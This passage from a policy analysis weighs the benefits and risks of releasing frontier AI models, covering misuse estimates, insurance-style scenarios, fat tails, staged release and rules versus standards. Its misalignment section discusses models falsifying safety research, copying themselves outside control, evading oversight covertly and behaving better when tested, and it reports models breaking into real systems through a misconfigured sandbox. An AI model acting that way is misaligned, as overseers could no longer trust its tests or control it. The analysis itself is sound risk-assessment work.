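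Multiplying the central estimates also underestimates the risk. If the harm is equally likely to be 25 billion or 400 billion dollars, the average is 212.5 billion, more than twice the central figure. The same happens with the other factors, and under the assumptions above the average for the whole product is about 8 billion dollars, which is the figure needed to compare expected values. Heron's claimed benefits of 4 billion dollars are more than the product of the authority's best guesses but less than this average.

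Even if more testing established that the added chance was exactly 0.5 percentage points, the range for the expected harm would narrow only to $0.18 billion to $22 billion, because the other three factors would be just as uncertain.

### What the estimates rest on

Cybersecurity evaluations normally measure a model's hacking ability with its safeguards switched off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). This keeps the estimate of ability separate from the safeguards, so the authority doesn't count the safeguards twice. But a test shows only what the model did with the tools and instructions the testers gave it, and a criminal with better tools may get more out of it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models and the risks they pose, also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities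 are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

An uplift trial measures the added chance of success more directly. Researchers give the model to some volunteers and only ordinary tools to others, set everyone the same task and compare how many succeed. This works well only when the outcome is common. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent, they would need about 3,400 attempts with Heron and 3,400 without it. So they have to test easier tasks or single steps instead, and infer what the results mean for a whole attack.

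Uplift results also go out of date. In a 2024 exercise by the research institute RAND, teams played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little appreciable difference. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) ask whether the same teams might later have converged on a deadlier weapon or found other uses for the model. By October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was reporting "concerning results in bio uplift trials", in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Both findings can be true because the models are more than two years apart.

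Amodei said that Anthropic had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. Records of such attempts are some of the best evidence of how many people would try, because they involve real users, but a developer can count only the attempts it notices.

The share of dangerous requests that gets past the safeguards depends on how often a filter works when it is running and on how much of the traffic it covers. Suppose Heron's filter stops 95 per cent of dangerous requests but runs on only 90 per cent of conversations. Then 14.5 per cent of dangerous requests get through, nearly three times the 5 per cent expected from the filter's test score. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April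 2026. A test of the filter itself would not have revealed this gap, though the added danger may have been small because contractors are much less likely than the general public to include a terrorist.

If the developer publishes Heron's weights, users can remove the safeguards, and the share that gets past them rises towards 100 per cent. With the other central estimates unchanged, the expected harm increases from 2 billion dollars to 20 billion.

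### Marginal risk and the problem of small steps

Because the formula counts only the added chance of success, it measures marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already pose. This is the right measure for a single decision, because blocking Heron would not stop a group that would have succeeded without it.

Marginal risk can mislead over a series of decisions. If each of ten successive models raises the expected harm from cyberattacks by 10 per cent, an authority that compares each model with the one before it may approve them all because each increase is small, although together they multiply the expected harm by 2.6. Small benefits can be overlooked in the same way.

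Competition between developers makes this worse. Two companies might apply in the same week to release equally capable models, and each could truthfully say that its model adds almost no risk if the other is available. If the authority accepts both arguments, it approves both models, and attackers gain an ability they would not have had if it had refused both.

One remedy is to measure every release against the same baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how AI changes the risk of cyberattacks, starting from a baseline with little or no use of AI. An authority could track the total risk added relative to such a baseline and publish it beside the marginal risk of each new model. The baseline becomes more hypothetical every year, as attackers who work without AI become harder to find. A large total also doesn't prove that refusing the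 next model would help, particularly if most of the risk comes from open-weight models that nobody can recall.

The authority also has to decide whether to count Heron's repairs as a benefit or as a reduction in risk, since it can't count them as both. A repaired flaw lowers the chance of success for every attacker, including those who never use Heron.

### Models of cyber misuse

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* attempts to estimate the whole chain for cyberattacks in six steps. The researchers choose a set of representative attack scenarios and break each one into stages. They estimate the baseline risk from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. Next they pick indicators of what AI adds, such as scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). They estimate how a given score would change each part of the scenario, then combine the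 estimates across experts and stages.

Four cybersecurity experts helped develop and refine the nine scenarios, and one expert with the relevant background reviewed each baseline. Nine experts estimated the effect of AI in a Delphi study, in which participants give separate estimates, see each other's reasoning and then revise. This tends to reduce the influence of the most outspoken participants. The method cannot supply knowledge that none of the nine has, and agreement among experts is weak evidence that they are right about attacks that have never happened.

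Experts are also slow and expensive, and every new model needs new estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore explores using a language model in their place. The researchers give the model a series of invented expert profiles, ask it for an estimate and its reasons under each one, and take the average. They describe four checks on the results:

- whether the model can predict how hard a hacking exercise is from its description
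- whether its estimates of AI's effect rise as the benchmark tasks get harder
- whether its estimates move in the right direction when the imagined attacker or defender gets stronger
- how its estimates compare with those of human experts

The first check compares the model's answers with the results of people who attempted the exercises. The next two show only that the estimates are consistent, and a consistent estimate can still be ten times too high. Comparing the model with human experts helps only as far as the experts are accurate. None of the checks compares a forecast with the number of attacks that later took place. Averaging over profiles may not help much either, because the same model produces the estimates for all of them and is likely to repeat its mistakes.

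The methodology also leaves out AI's effect on any step that attackers already complete more than 85 per cent of the time. This matters little for a single step, because there is little room to improve. But an attack with five steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, works 59 per cent of the time. If AI made every step certain, the attack's chance of success would rise to 100 per cent, and the methodology would not count any of that increase.

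These models are still useful to a regulator because the researchers state each factor separately, so a critic can dispute the estimated number of attackers without rejecting the rest. They are more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for distinguishing a 2 per cent chance from a 5 per cent one.

### Scenarios and underwriters

The formula also leaves out attacks that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues regard this as the central difficulty. A drug regulator may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does. With frontier AI, analysts can't even list the events whose probabilities they need to estimate.

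Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. They propose a process for continually moving events out of the third group. One team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers would combine the results. The teams would then repeat the process, using the underwriters' questions to improve the next set of scenarios.

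This method is modelled on an exercise that the US government already requires of insurers. In one version, a car bomb explodes on a named street corner in Atlanta and spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. The instructions give the amount of explosive, the wind direction and the neighbourhoods where the dust will settle. An insurer can look up which buildings and workers it covers there and estimate what it would have to pay, although no such attack has ever happened.

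Carpenter and colleagues base their mathematics on a standard insurance model, in which catastrophes happen at random at some average rate and each causes a loss of random size. The expected loss per year is the rate multiplied by the average loss. If an attack happens once in 50 years on average and causes 100 billion dollars of damage, the expected loss is 2 billion dollars a year, the same as in Heron's case. An analyst who relied only on experience would probably miss this risk, because the chance of no such attack in any given ten years is 82 per cent.

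Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to correct excessive fear as well as complacency, since an underwriter who has to work through a vague disaster story may find that it depends on several unlikely events. They want to keep the writers and the underwriters independent, which is sensible because people tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely.

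The insurance precedent is weaker than it looks, however. The Atlanta exercise estimates what the bomb would cost, not how likely it is, so it supports the estimate of harm per successful attack much better than the estimate of probability. Underwriters are also careful partly because their company pays when they are wrong, an incentive that is missing here because nobody has to sell a policy. Critics cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) have found that even real insurers sometimes charge too little to win customers. Ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophic AI risks. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurers could police these risks well, but only if lawmakers impose a carefully designed insurance requirement.

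Even so, the process would give an authority a list of scenarios, which it cannot count on developers to provide. Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier models are immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. One reason is that a model's capabilities depend on how users prompt it and which tools they connect to it.

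Ziosi and colleagues sort the gaps in AI risk management by cause. Some exist because scientists don't agree, others because AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, and others because companies haven't done what everyone agrees they should. An authority can fix this last kind of gap by requiring the agreed practice. For example, it could refuse to consider an application without a list of misuse scenarios. But no rule can settle how a benchmark score translates into a probability of attack, because nobody yet knows.

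### Why misalignment resists the chain

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Such a model might falsify safety research or copy itself to computers outside the developer's control. The misuse formula doesn't fit this risk because there are no attackers to count. The authority would have to estimate how likely the model is to do these things, mostly from the model's own behaviour.

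In its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of 15 July, Anthropic relies on qualitative judgments instead of numbers. The section on misalignment in high-stakes settings rests on eight claims, including that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the company would probably stop most of the harm in time. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk of catastrophic harm was low, having called it very low in February.

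An authority can't calculate an expected loss from a probability described only by a word such as "low." Probabilities of one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 could both reasonably count as low, but if the harm would be $1 trillion, the first gives an expected loss of $10 million and the second gives $1 billion.

The claims also depend on each other. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight without leaving evidence. If that is wrong, the absence of bad behaviour in the records means much less, and several other claims also lose support.

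Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its training of the models to behave well.

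Jurkovic and colleagues described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called their review relatively lightweight because they saw only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

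METR and Anthropic agreed on the conclusion but gave different weight to the reasons for it, and the reasons determine how long it will hold. If a model is safe because it is well aligned, a more capable model trained the same way may be safe too. But protection that comes from limited capability disappears as models improve, which Kinniment and colleagues report is happening rapidly.

METR's doubt about detection matters because a clean result is weaker evidence of safety when the tests are more likely to miss a misaligned model. Suppose an authority starts with a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and the tests never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1 per cent if the tests would catch nine in ten misaligned models, but only to about 8 per cent if they would catch two in ten. Anthropic has deliberately trained some models to misbehave,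 which gives some evidence of how well tests detect misalignment, but a model that became misaligned by accident may be harder to catch.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its own report. METR (2026) named it as a possible weakness in the company's tests in an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Those tests had also missed some minor misaligned behaviour, so METR suspected that there was more to find.

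METR still judged the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 to be very low, though not negligible. It was confident partly because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. An authority deciding before release would not have that evidence. A few weeks without an incident is also weak evidence about rare disasters. A model with a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster within a year would have a more than 99 per cent chance of causing none in its first month, and so would a model with a 2 per cent chance.

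Even with better access, reviewers may remain uncertain about the risk. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, using extensive private data. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to combine it. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

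Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the main obstacle is the state of the science. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on it. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently limit the risk even a few months ahead. Because there is no agreed method, an outside reviewer can't check whether a company followed one.

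### What an authority could check within weeks

An outside authority could check Heron's measured ability fastest. If its staff had access to the model without safeguards, they could repeat the network test in days and try better tools than the developer used. They could also hire people to attack the safeguards, and could ask for records showing which conversations the filters cover.

Checking a developer's records is harder, because there are so many of them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth case only after it began collecting material for METR. It then scanned 481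 million transcripts and had its own model, Claude, review the 9.2 million that the initial scan flagged. A person spending a minute on each of those would have needed about 77 years of full-time work. An authority would have to use AI for the same job and decide whether to trust the developer's model to do it.

The authority can't establish the number of attackers or the harm from a successful attack in a few weeks, but it could commission scenarios and loss estimates in advance and update them every year. It could use the same figures for every applicant, since a collapsed payment system, for example, costs much the same whichever model the attackers used. Developers would then have fewer numbers to dispute, and the authority could spend the review on the model itself. To estimate how much the model raises an attack's chance of success, the authority could run short trials of single steps,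 but it would still need a contested method to turn those results into the chance that a whole attack succeeds.

Misalignment is the hardest risk to assess in a review of this length. METR published its review of the Opus 4.6 report about a month after the date of the version it assessed, and mostly examined Anthropic's reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally over a single month, and it came out in May. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) said that regularly assessing a whole company is much more promising for this risk than assessing one model when it is publicly released.

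Under that approach, the authority would assess each developer every few months and, at each release, check only what had changed since the last assessment. This would also cover models that a company uses internally and never releases. But the assessments would have to be frequent. METR's October review of Anthropic's report appeared 14 weeks after the date the report covered, a long delay for a conclusion that depends on the models not being capable enough.

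## Combining benefits and risks into a decision

Once an authority has estimated what a release would gain and what it might cost, the simplest way to decide is to compare the two. If the only cost is the chance of a disaster, the authority should allow the release when

probability of disaster < benefit / loss

Suppose a release would bring benefits of 50 billion dollars and carry some chance of a disaster costing 10 trillion. The break-even probability is 50 billion divided by 10 trillion, or 0.5 per cent. For Heron, the break-even probability was 4 per cent, because the possible loss was only 25 times the claimed benefit.

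The rule is easy to apply only if every estimate leads to the same decision. The chance of a disaster depends on so many uncertain figures that experts might put it anywhere from 0.01 to 5 per cent. At 0.01 per cent the expected loss is 1 billion dollars, far below the benefit of 50 billion, but at 5 per cent it is 500 billion, ten times the benefit.

Averaging the estimates doesn't solve the problem. If nine experts say 0.01 per cent and one says 5 per cent, the average is 0.509 per cent, so a single pessimist has blocked a release that the median expert would have allowed. An authority that finds all ten equally credible and wants the highest expected value should use the average, but it would do better to find out why the pessimist disagrees, since the decision depends almost entirely on whether the pessimist is right.

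### Putting a price on lives

US government agencies value a life at about 10 million dollars when they assess safety rules. The figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay 100 dollars to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one expected death. At that value, a disaster that kills a million people and does no other damage costs 10 trillion dollars.

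The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this value to human extinction in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person, more than a year's GDP per head in the United States. If a disaster killed all 340 million or so Americans, the loss would be 3.4 quadrillion dollars, so benefits of 50 billion dollars would justify a risk of only about 1 in 68,000. No existing test can distinguish a risk of that size from one ten times larger.

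The price people put on small risks probably doesn't apply to a disaster on this scale either. The amount they pay for a slightly safer car doesn't show how much they would accept for the death of everyone they know. In Jones's models, the certain death of a tenth of the population is equivalent to a 10 per cent chance of extinction, but many people think the chance of extinction is much worse because nobody would be left to recover.

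Some people treat extinction as an infinite loss. The break-even probability is then zero, so the authority must refuse any release that carries the slightest chance of extinction, unless refusing carries some chance of it too. It might, for example, if a less careful developer takes the lead or if the model would have helped to stop a pandemic. This may be the right way to think about extinction, but it doesn't make the decision easier, because the authority must ignore ordinary benefits and work out which of two tiny probabilities is larger.

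Jones (2025) estimates how much to spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. In the main example, there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction at the end of a decade. Spending a whole year's GDP would lower that to 0.75 per cent, and no amount of spending could lower it below 0.5 per cent. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, even without counting future generations. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other assumptions. The average answer was 8.1 per cent, but in a third of the simulations the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

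The same reasoning applies to the conditions an authority attaches to a release. If a disaster would cost 10 trillion dollars, reducing its probability from 0.6 to 0.4 per cent is worth 20 billion. At 0.6 per cent, a release with benefits of 50 billion has an expected net loss of 10 billion. If the developer can lower the probability to 0.4 per cent by spending 5 billion on safeguards, the release has an expected net gain of 5 billion.

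### How much extra wealth is worth

Very large benefits are also hard to value, because an extra dollar matters less to people who are already rich. Jones (2023) shows how much the acceptable risk depends on this effect in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper published in a journal in 2024. In one of its models, AI raises annual growth in consumption per person from 2 to 10 per cent but carries a one-off risk, at the start, of killing everyone. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking.

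The answer depends on a number that economists call the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If it is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, so wellbeing can rise without limit. If it is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling however rich people become. Jones found these acceptable risks of extinction:

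| Coefficient | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For the same growth, the acceptable risk ranges from about one in three to one in fifty. Testing cannot settle which figure is right, because the disagreement is about the value of wealth. Jones prefers coefficients above 1, partly because a coefficient of 1 would justify almost any risk of extinction in return for infinite consumption.

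A much larger risk is acceptable if AI lengthens lives, because the value of longer life doesn't shrink as people get richer. In Jones's model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Giving more weight to the future can then raise the acceptable risk, since later generations would live longer too. In one example the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent. If AI brings only wealth, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk.

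No single release will raise growth to 10 per cent a year, so these figures are little help in deciding whether to approve one. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year. On that assumption, a release that permanently raised everyone's consumption by 0.1 per cent would justify an extinction risk of about 0.017 per cent (0.1 / 6), or 1 in 6,000. This holds for all three coefficients in the table, because the disputed coefficient hardly matters for small gains. An authority can decide on one such release without settling how much a vastly richer world would be worth, but it still needs to know whether the risk is above or below 1 in 6,000.

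### When the rarest disasters dominate

The break-even rule assumes one disaster of known size, but a release could cause losses of many sizes. In this invented example, each loss is ten times larger than the one above it but only five times less likely:

| Loss | Probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | $0.1 billion |
| $10 billion | 2% | $0.2 billion |
| $100 billion | 0.4% | $0.4 billion |
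| $1 trillion | 0.08% | $0.8 billion |
| $10 trillion | 0.016% | $1.6 billion |
| $100 trillion | 0.0032% | $3.2 billion |

The first five rows add up to 3.1 billion dollars, less than Heron's claimed benefits of 4 billion. The sixth row raises the total to 6.3 billion, so the authority should refuse. The decision depends on whether an analyst thought to include an event with a 1-in-31,000 chance, and further rows would keep raising the total. Such a distribution has a fat tail, meaning the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get more extreme.

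The economist Martin Weitzman argued that analysts should expect fat tails whenever they study catastrophes outside human experience. He derived a result now known as the "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009). The theorem starts from uncertainty about future consumption. Suppose consumption growth follows a bell curve, and analysts must estimate the curve's width from a limited number of observations. Once they allow for errors in that estimate, the bell curve becomes a similar-looking curve with fatter tails, in which a collapse in consumption is much more likely.

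Weitzman then considered what an extra unit of consumption would be worth in such a collapse. In the standard models, its value rises without limit as consumption falls towards zero. If analysts know the width of the bell curve, the probability of a collapse falls faster than this value rises, and the expected value is finite. With the fatter tails, the value rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected value is infinite. Taken literally, this means society should give up almost everything today to secure one extra unit of consumption in the future. The expected value would still be infinite with more data, because the tails remain too fat after any finite number of observations.

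Weitzman avoided this conclusion by assuming that consumption can't fall below some minimum. The minimum depends on what society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction, much as the value of a life depends on what people pay for safety. This makes the answer finite, but Weitzman admitted that it could be "distressingly dependent" on a very large number that nobody knows.

William Nordhaus, another economist who studied climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which concern the exact shape of the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. Nordhaus (2010) accepted that under those conditions society's expected loss is indefinitely large and ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't work. The usual methods still work in other cases. Weitzman (2011) was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the theorem's particular form.

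Another objection to the theorem is that the same mathematics could apply to asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, and society can't spend nearly everything it has on preventing each of them. It could also apply to the consequences of refusing a release. These objections don't refute Weitzman's more modest point that if rare disasters account for most of the expected loss, an authority can't safely leave them out just because the evidence about them is poor. The authority should at least publish the largest loss it counted and show whether a larger one would have changed the decision.

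### The value of waiting

The break-even rule compares releasing a model now with never releasing it, but an authority can also wait for better evidence. Suppose it thinks a model has an 80 per cent chance of being harmless and a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that releasing a dangerous model carries a 2 per cent chance of the 10-trillion-dollar disaster. The overall chance of disaster is 0.4 per cent, so the expected loss is 40 billion dollars. If the benefits are 50 billion dollars, the release passes the break-even test by 10 billion.

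But a few months of testing might show whether the model is dangerous, at a cost of 5 billion dollars in delayed benefits. The authority would then release the model if it is harmless, for a gain to society of 45 billion, and otherwise refuse it, for no gain. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 45, or 36 billion dollars on average, compared with 10 billion for an immediate release. Even if the test misses half of all dangerous models, waiting is worth 20.5 billion.

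Economists call this advantage of waiting an option value. It exists because the authority can reverse a refusal but not a disaster, and expects to learn something useful in the meantime. If the evidence will be no better in six months, waiting only costs money. This is a serious problem for misalignment, since researchers have no settled way to test for it. A delay would help only if they used the time to develop better tests.

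Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this idea to a technology that spreads through the economy sector by sector. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and by then some sectors may be unable to give it up. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so the best policy is to start slowly and speed up later.

Their main example starts with a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. Half the sectors using the technology can't abandon it after a disaster, and the damage is one to five times the value of those sectors' output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

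Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and a short delay matters less when the benefits will keep growing for a long time. If the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster improvement justifies faster adoption instead.

These periods depend heavily on the example's assumptions, so they aren't a forecast for AI. The example assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting sacrifices almost no benefit at first. It also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few sectors adopt the technology. If people learn about the danger mainly by using the technology, slow adoption slows the learning.

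### A limited test and a second decision

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study how to regulate an AI model when evidence of harm comes from its use. They assume one developer, one regulator and two periods. Harm to the public is proportional to the number of users, but nobody knows the harm per user. The developer can release the model to a small group in the first period, which may reveal the harm per user before the second. Without regulation, the developer releases the model too widely, because other people suffer most of the harm and the developer is more optimistic than the regulator.

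The textbook solution is to make the developer pay a tax equal to the harm it causes. This works only if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. Suppose a release would earn the developer 100 million dollars and might cause 10 billion dollars of harm. The regulator puts the chance of that harm at 2 per cent, so it expects a loss of 200 million and thinks the release is a mistake. The developer puts the chance at 0.5 per cent, so it expects a tax bill of 50 million and goes ahead. The developer may also go bankrupt before it can pay for a large disaster.

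The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. But the size of the first test a developer chooses also depends on what it expects to learn. An optimistic developer expects the test to go well and lead to a profitable full release, so it wants to test on too many people. To correct this, the regulator would have to set the tax according to the developer's beliefs, which it can't observe. If the regulator asked, the developer would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic, because pessimists would pay less. With a single tax rate for everyone, optimistic developers would run larger tests than pessimistic ones, although the right size is the same for all of them.

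Guerreiro and colleagues show that approval in two stages solves this problem. If the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, the regulator allows a full release immediately. If not, it sets a maximum number of test users. After the test, it either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because a developer that wants a wider release than the regulator does will test the model on the maximum number of users.

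The right number of test users depends on how much they are likely to reveal and how much harm they might cause. In the model, the first users reveal the most. Under one plausible set of assumptions, a test on a million people is certain to produce useful information, a test on 250,000 has a 50 per cent chance, and a test on 10,000 has a 10 per cent chance.

This approach works only if the regulator can reverse the release. Otherwise there is no second decision, and the best policy in the model is a single break-even test. A developer that wants to publish an AI model's weights should therefore offer it as a hosted service first. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as a real example of a limited test. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 followed a similar order.

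The assumption that harm grows with the number of users fits fraud or misinformation better than terrorism. A single user could start a pandemic, and a test in 10,000 hospitals would not show what a terrorist might do with the model. For such risks, an authority has to choose test users it trusts and pay experts to attempt the misuse. Guerreiro and colleagues also judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator that misjudges the risk will build its mistake into the two-stage rule.

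Competition between developers can also make a mandatory delay counterproductive. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper, models two companies racing to release first. Suppose both would release after 12 months of work, and the government then requires a three-month wait between submission and release, during which nobody may change the model. The companies respond by submitting after nine months, so the public gets the models on the same date but with three months less work in them. A minimum safety standard avoids this, because a company gains nothing by submitting a model that will fail.

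Qi assumes that more development always makes a model safer, while Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage. Either assumption can be true, depending on whether the developer spends the extra months on safeguards or on new abilities. A regulator can avoid much of Qi's problem by letting developers improve the safeguards during the review.

### Deciding without agreed probabilities

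Experts sometimes disagree so deeply that an authority has no good reason to choose one probability over another. Researchers call this deep uncertainty. Suppose the chance of the 10-trillion-dollar disaster is either 0.01 or 5 per cent, and nobody can say which is more likely. A full release has an expected gain of 49 billion dollars in the low-risk case and an expected loss of 450 billion in the high-risk case. A staged release, which the authority would stop if the early evidence were bad, might gain 40 billion or lose 10 billion. In billions of dollars, the choices are:

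| Choice | Low risk | High risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 49 | −450 | 450 |
| Staged release | 40 | −10 | 10 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 49 |

An authority following the maximin rule picks the option with the best worst-case result, so it will refuse the release, since refusal never loses anything. The minimax regret rule instead compares each option with the best one available in the same case, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Refusal forgoes 49 billion dollars if the risk turns out to be low, while a staged release is never more than 10 billion worse than the best option, so minimax regret favours the staged release.

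In robust decision making, a method associated with RAND, analysts look for a choice that works reasonably well across many possible futures, then try to find the conditions under which it would fail. In this example, a staged release has the highest expected value as long as the probability of the high-risk case is between 2 and 80 per cent, so people who disagree strongly about the risk could still agree on the decision. The staged release would fail if the authority couldn't stop it in time, so the authority should investigate whether it could.

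Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, found something similar in a model of how an AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and making its models more capable. One rule in the model moves computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on. It reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent in one case and from 25 to 14 per cent in another. In both cases it does almost as well as the best alternative Gan tested. The probabilities come from an imagined scenario, but they show that a regulator may not need to settle how large a risk is before choosing how to reduce it.

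Critics object that worst-case rules forbid too much. Under maximin, the authority would refuse a release worth 50 trillion dollars if the worst case were a loss of one dollar. People can also imagine almost any new technology leading to disaster. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out that strict precaution can rule out every option, because doing nothing has dangers too. If the authority blocks Heron's release, an attacker may destroy a payment system through a flaw that Heron would have found.

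A more sensible version would apply maximin only when the worst case is catastrophic, irreversible and supported by some evidence, and the benefits are modest in comparison. This answers most of the objection, but the authority then has to decide how much evidence is enough, which is close to deciding how probable a disaster must be before it counts. Minimax regret is less extreme, but it also depends on which cases the authority judges plausible enough to consider.

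### How developers weigh benefits

Some developers say they weigh benefits in their own release decisions. Anthropic used to promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, as Qi notes, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. Anthropic now promises to explain whether its models' benefits justify their risks, so its policy has moved from a fixed limit towards balancing the two.

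A developer that weighs the benefits and risks of its own release has a stake in the decision, and in the model of Guerreiro and colleagues it approves releases that a regulator would refuse. Anthropic also describes the risk of misalignment only in words, so outsiders have no probability to weigh against the benefits.

In its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta said it would consider both benefits and risks when deciding how to develop and release its models. But it also said it would not release a model above its "high" risk threshold until safeguards had reduced the danger, and would stop developing one that reached the "critical" threshold. Under that policy, large benefits could help justify releasing a model with moderate risks, but not a more dangerous one.

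## Prohibitions and fixed thresholds

Under Meta's framework, benefits counted only up to a certain level of risk. A legislature can set the same kind of limit for every developer, for example by banning models that can take over a simulated company network. Lawmakers then weigh benefits against risks when they draft the law, and the officials reviewing Heron need only its test result.

Lawyers call a provision like this a rule, as opposed to a standard. A standard states a general aim, such as keeping unreasonably dangerous models off the market, and leaves officials or judges to decide what that means in each case.

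### What a rule costs to write and to use

The legal economist Louis Kaplow compared rules with standards in a 1992 article, *Rules Versus Standards*. A law against driving faster than 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a law against driving at an excessive speed is a standard. For Kaplow, the essential difference is that lawmakers decide what a rule forbids before anyone acts, whereas with a standard a judge decides afterward. A rule therefore costs more to write, because lawmakers have to study the problem in advance, but less each time somebody applies it or asks a lawyer about it.

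The number of cases therefore matters. Suppose the network test costs 30 million dollars to develop and 1 million to run on each model, while a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases costs 2 million to write and 5 million per review. The test costs 28 million more at the start but saves 4 million per model, so it breaks even at the seventh. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected only a few companies to be capable of training frontier models, each once or twice a year. Five companies training two models a year each would reach the seventh within nine months, so the test would recover its extra initial cost if it were still useful by then.

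Kaplow also considered the people who have to obey the law. A developer can easily find out what a rule forbids and plan around it. Under a standard, it has to guess how officials will judge a model it hasn't built yet, and it may spend a billion dollars on training before it learns that it guessed wrong. Clear rules also have a disadvantage, because a developer that knows the exact limit can aim to stay just below it.

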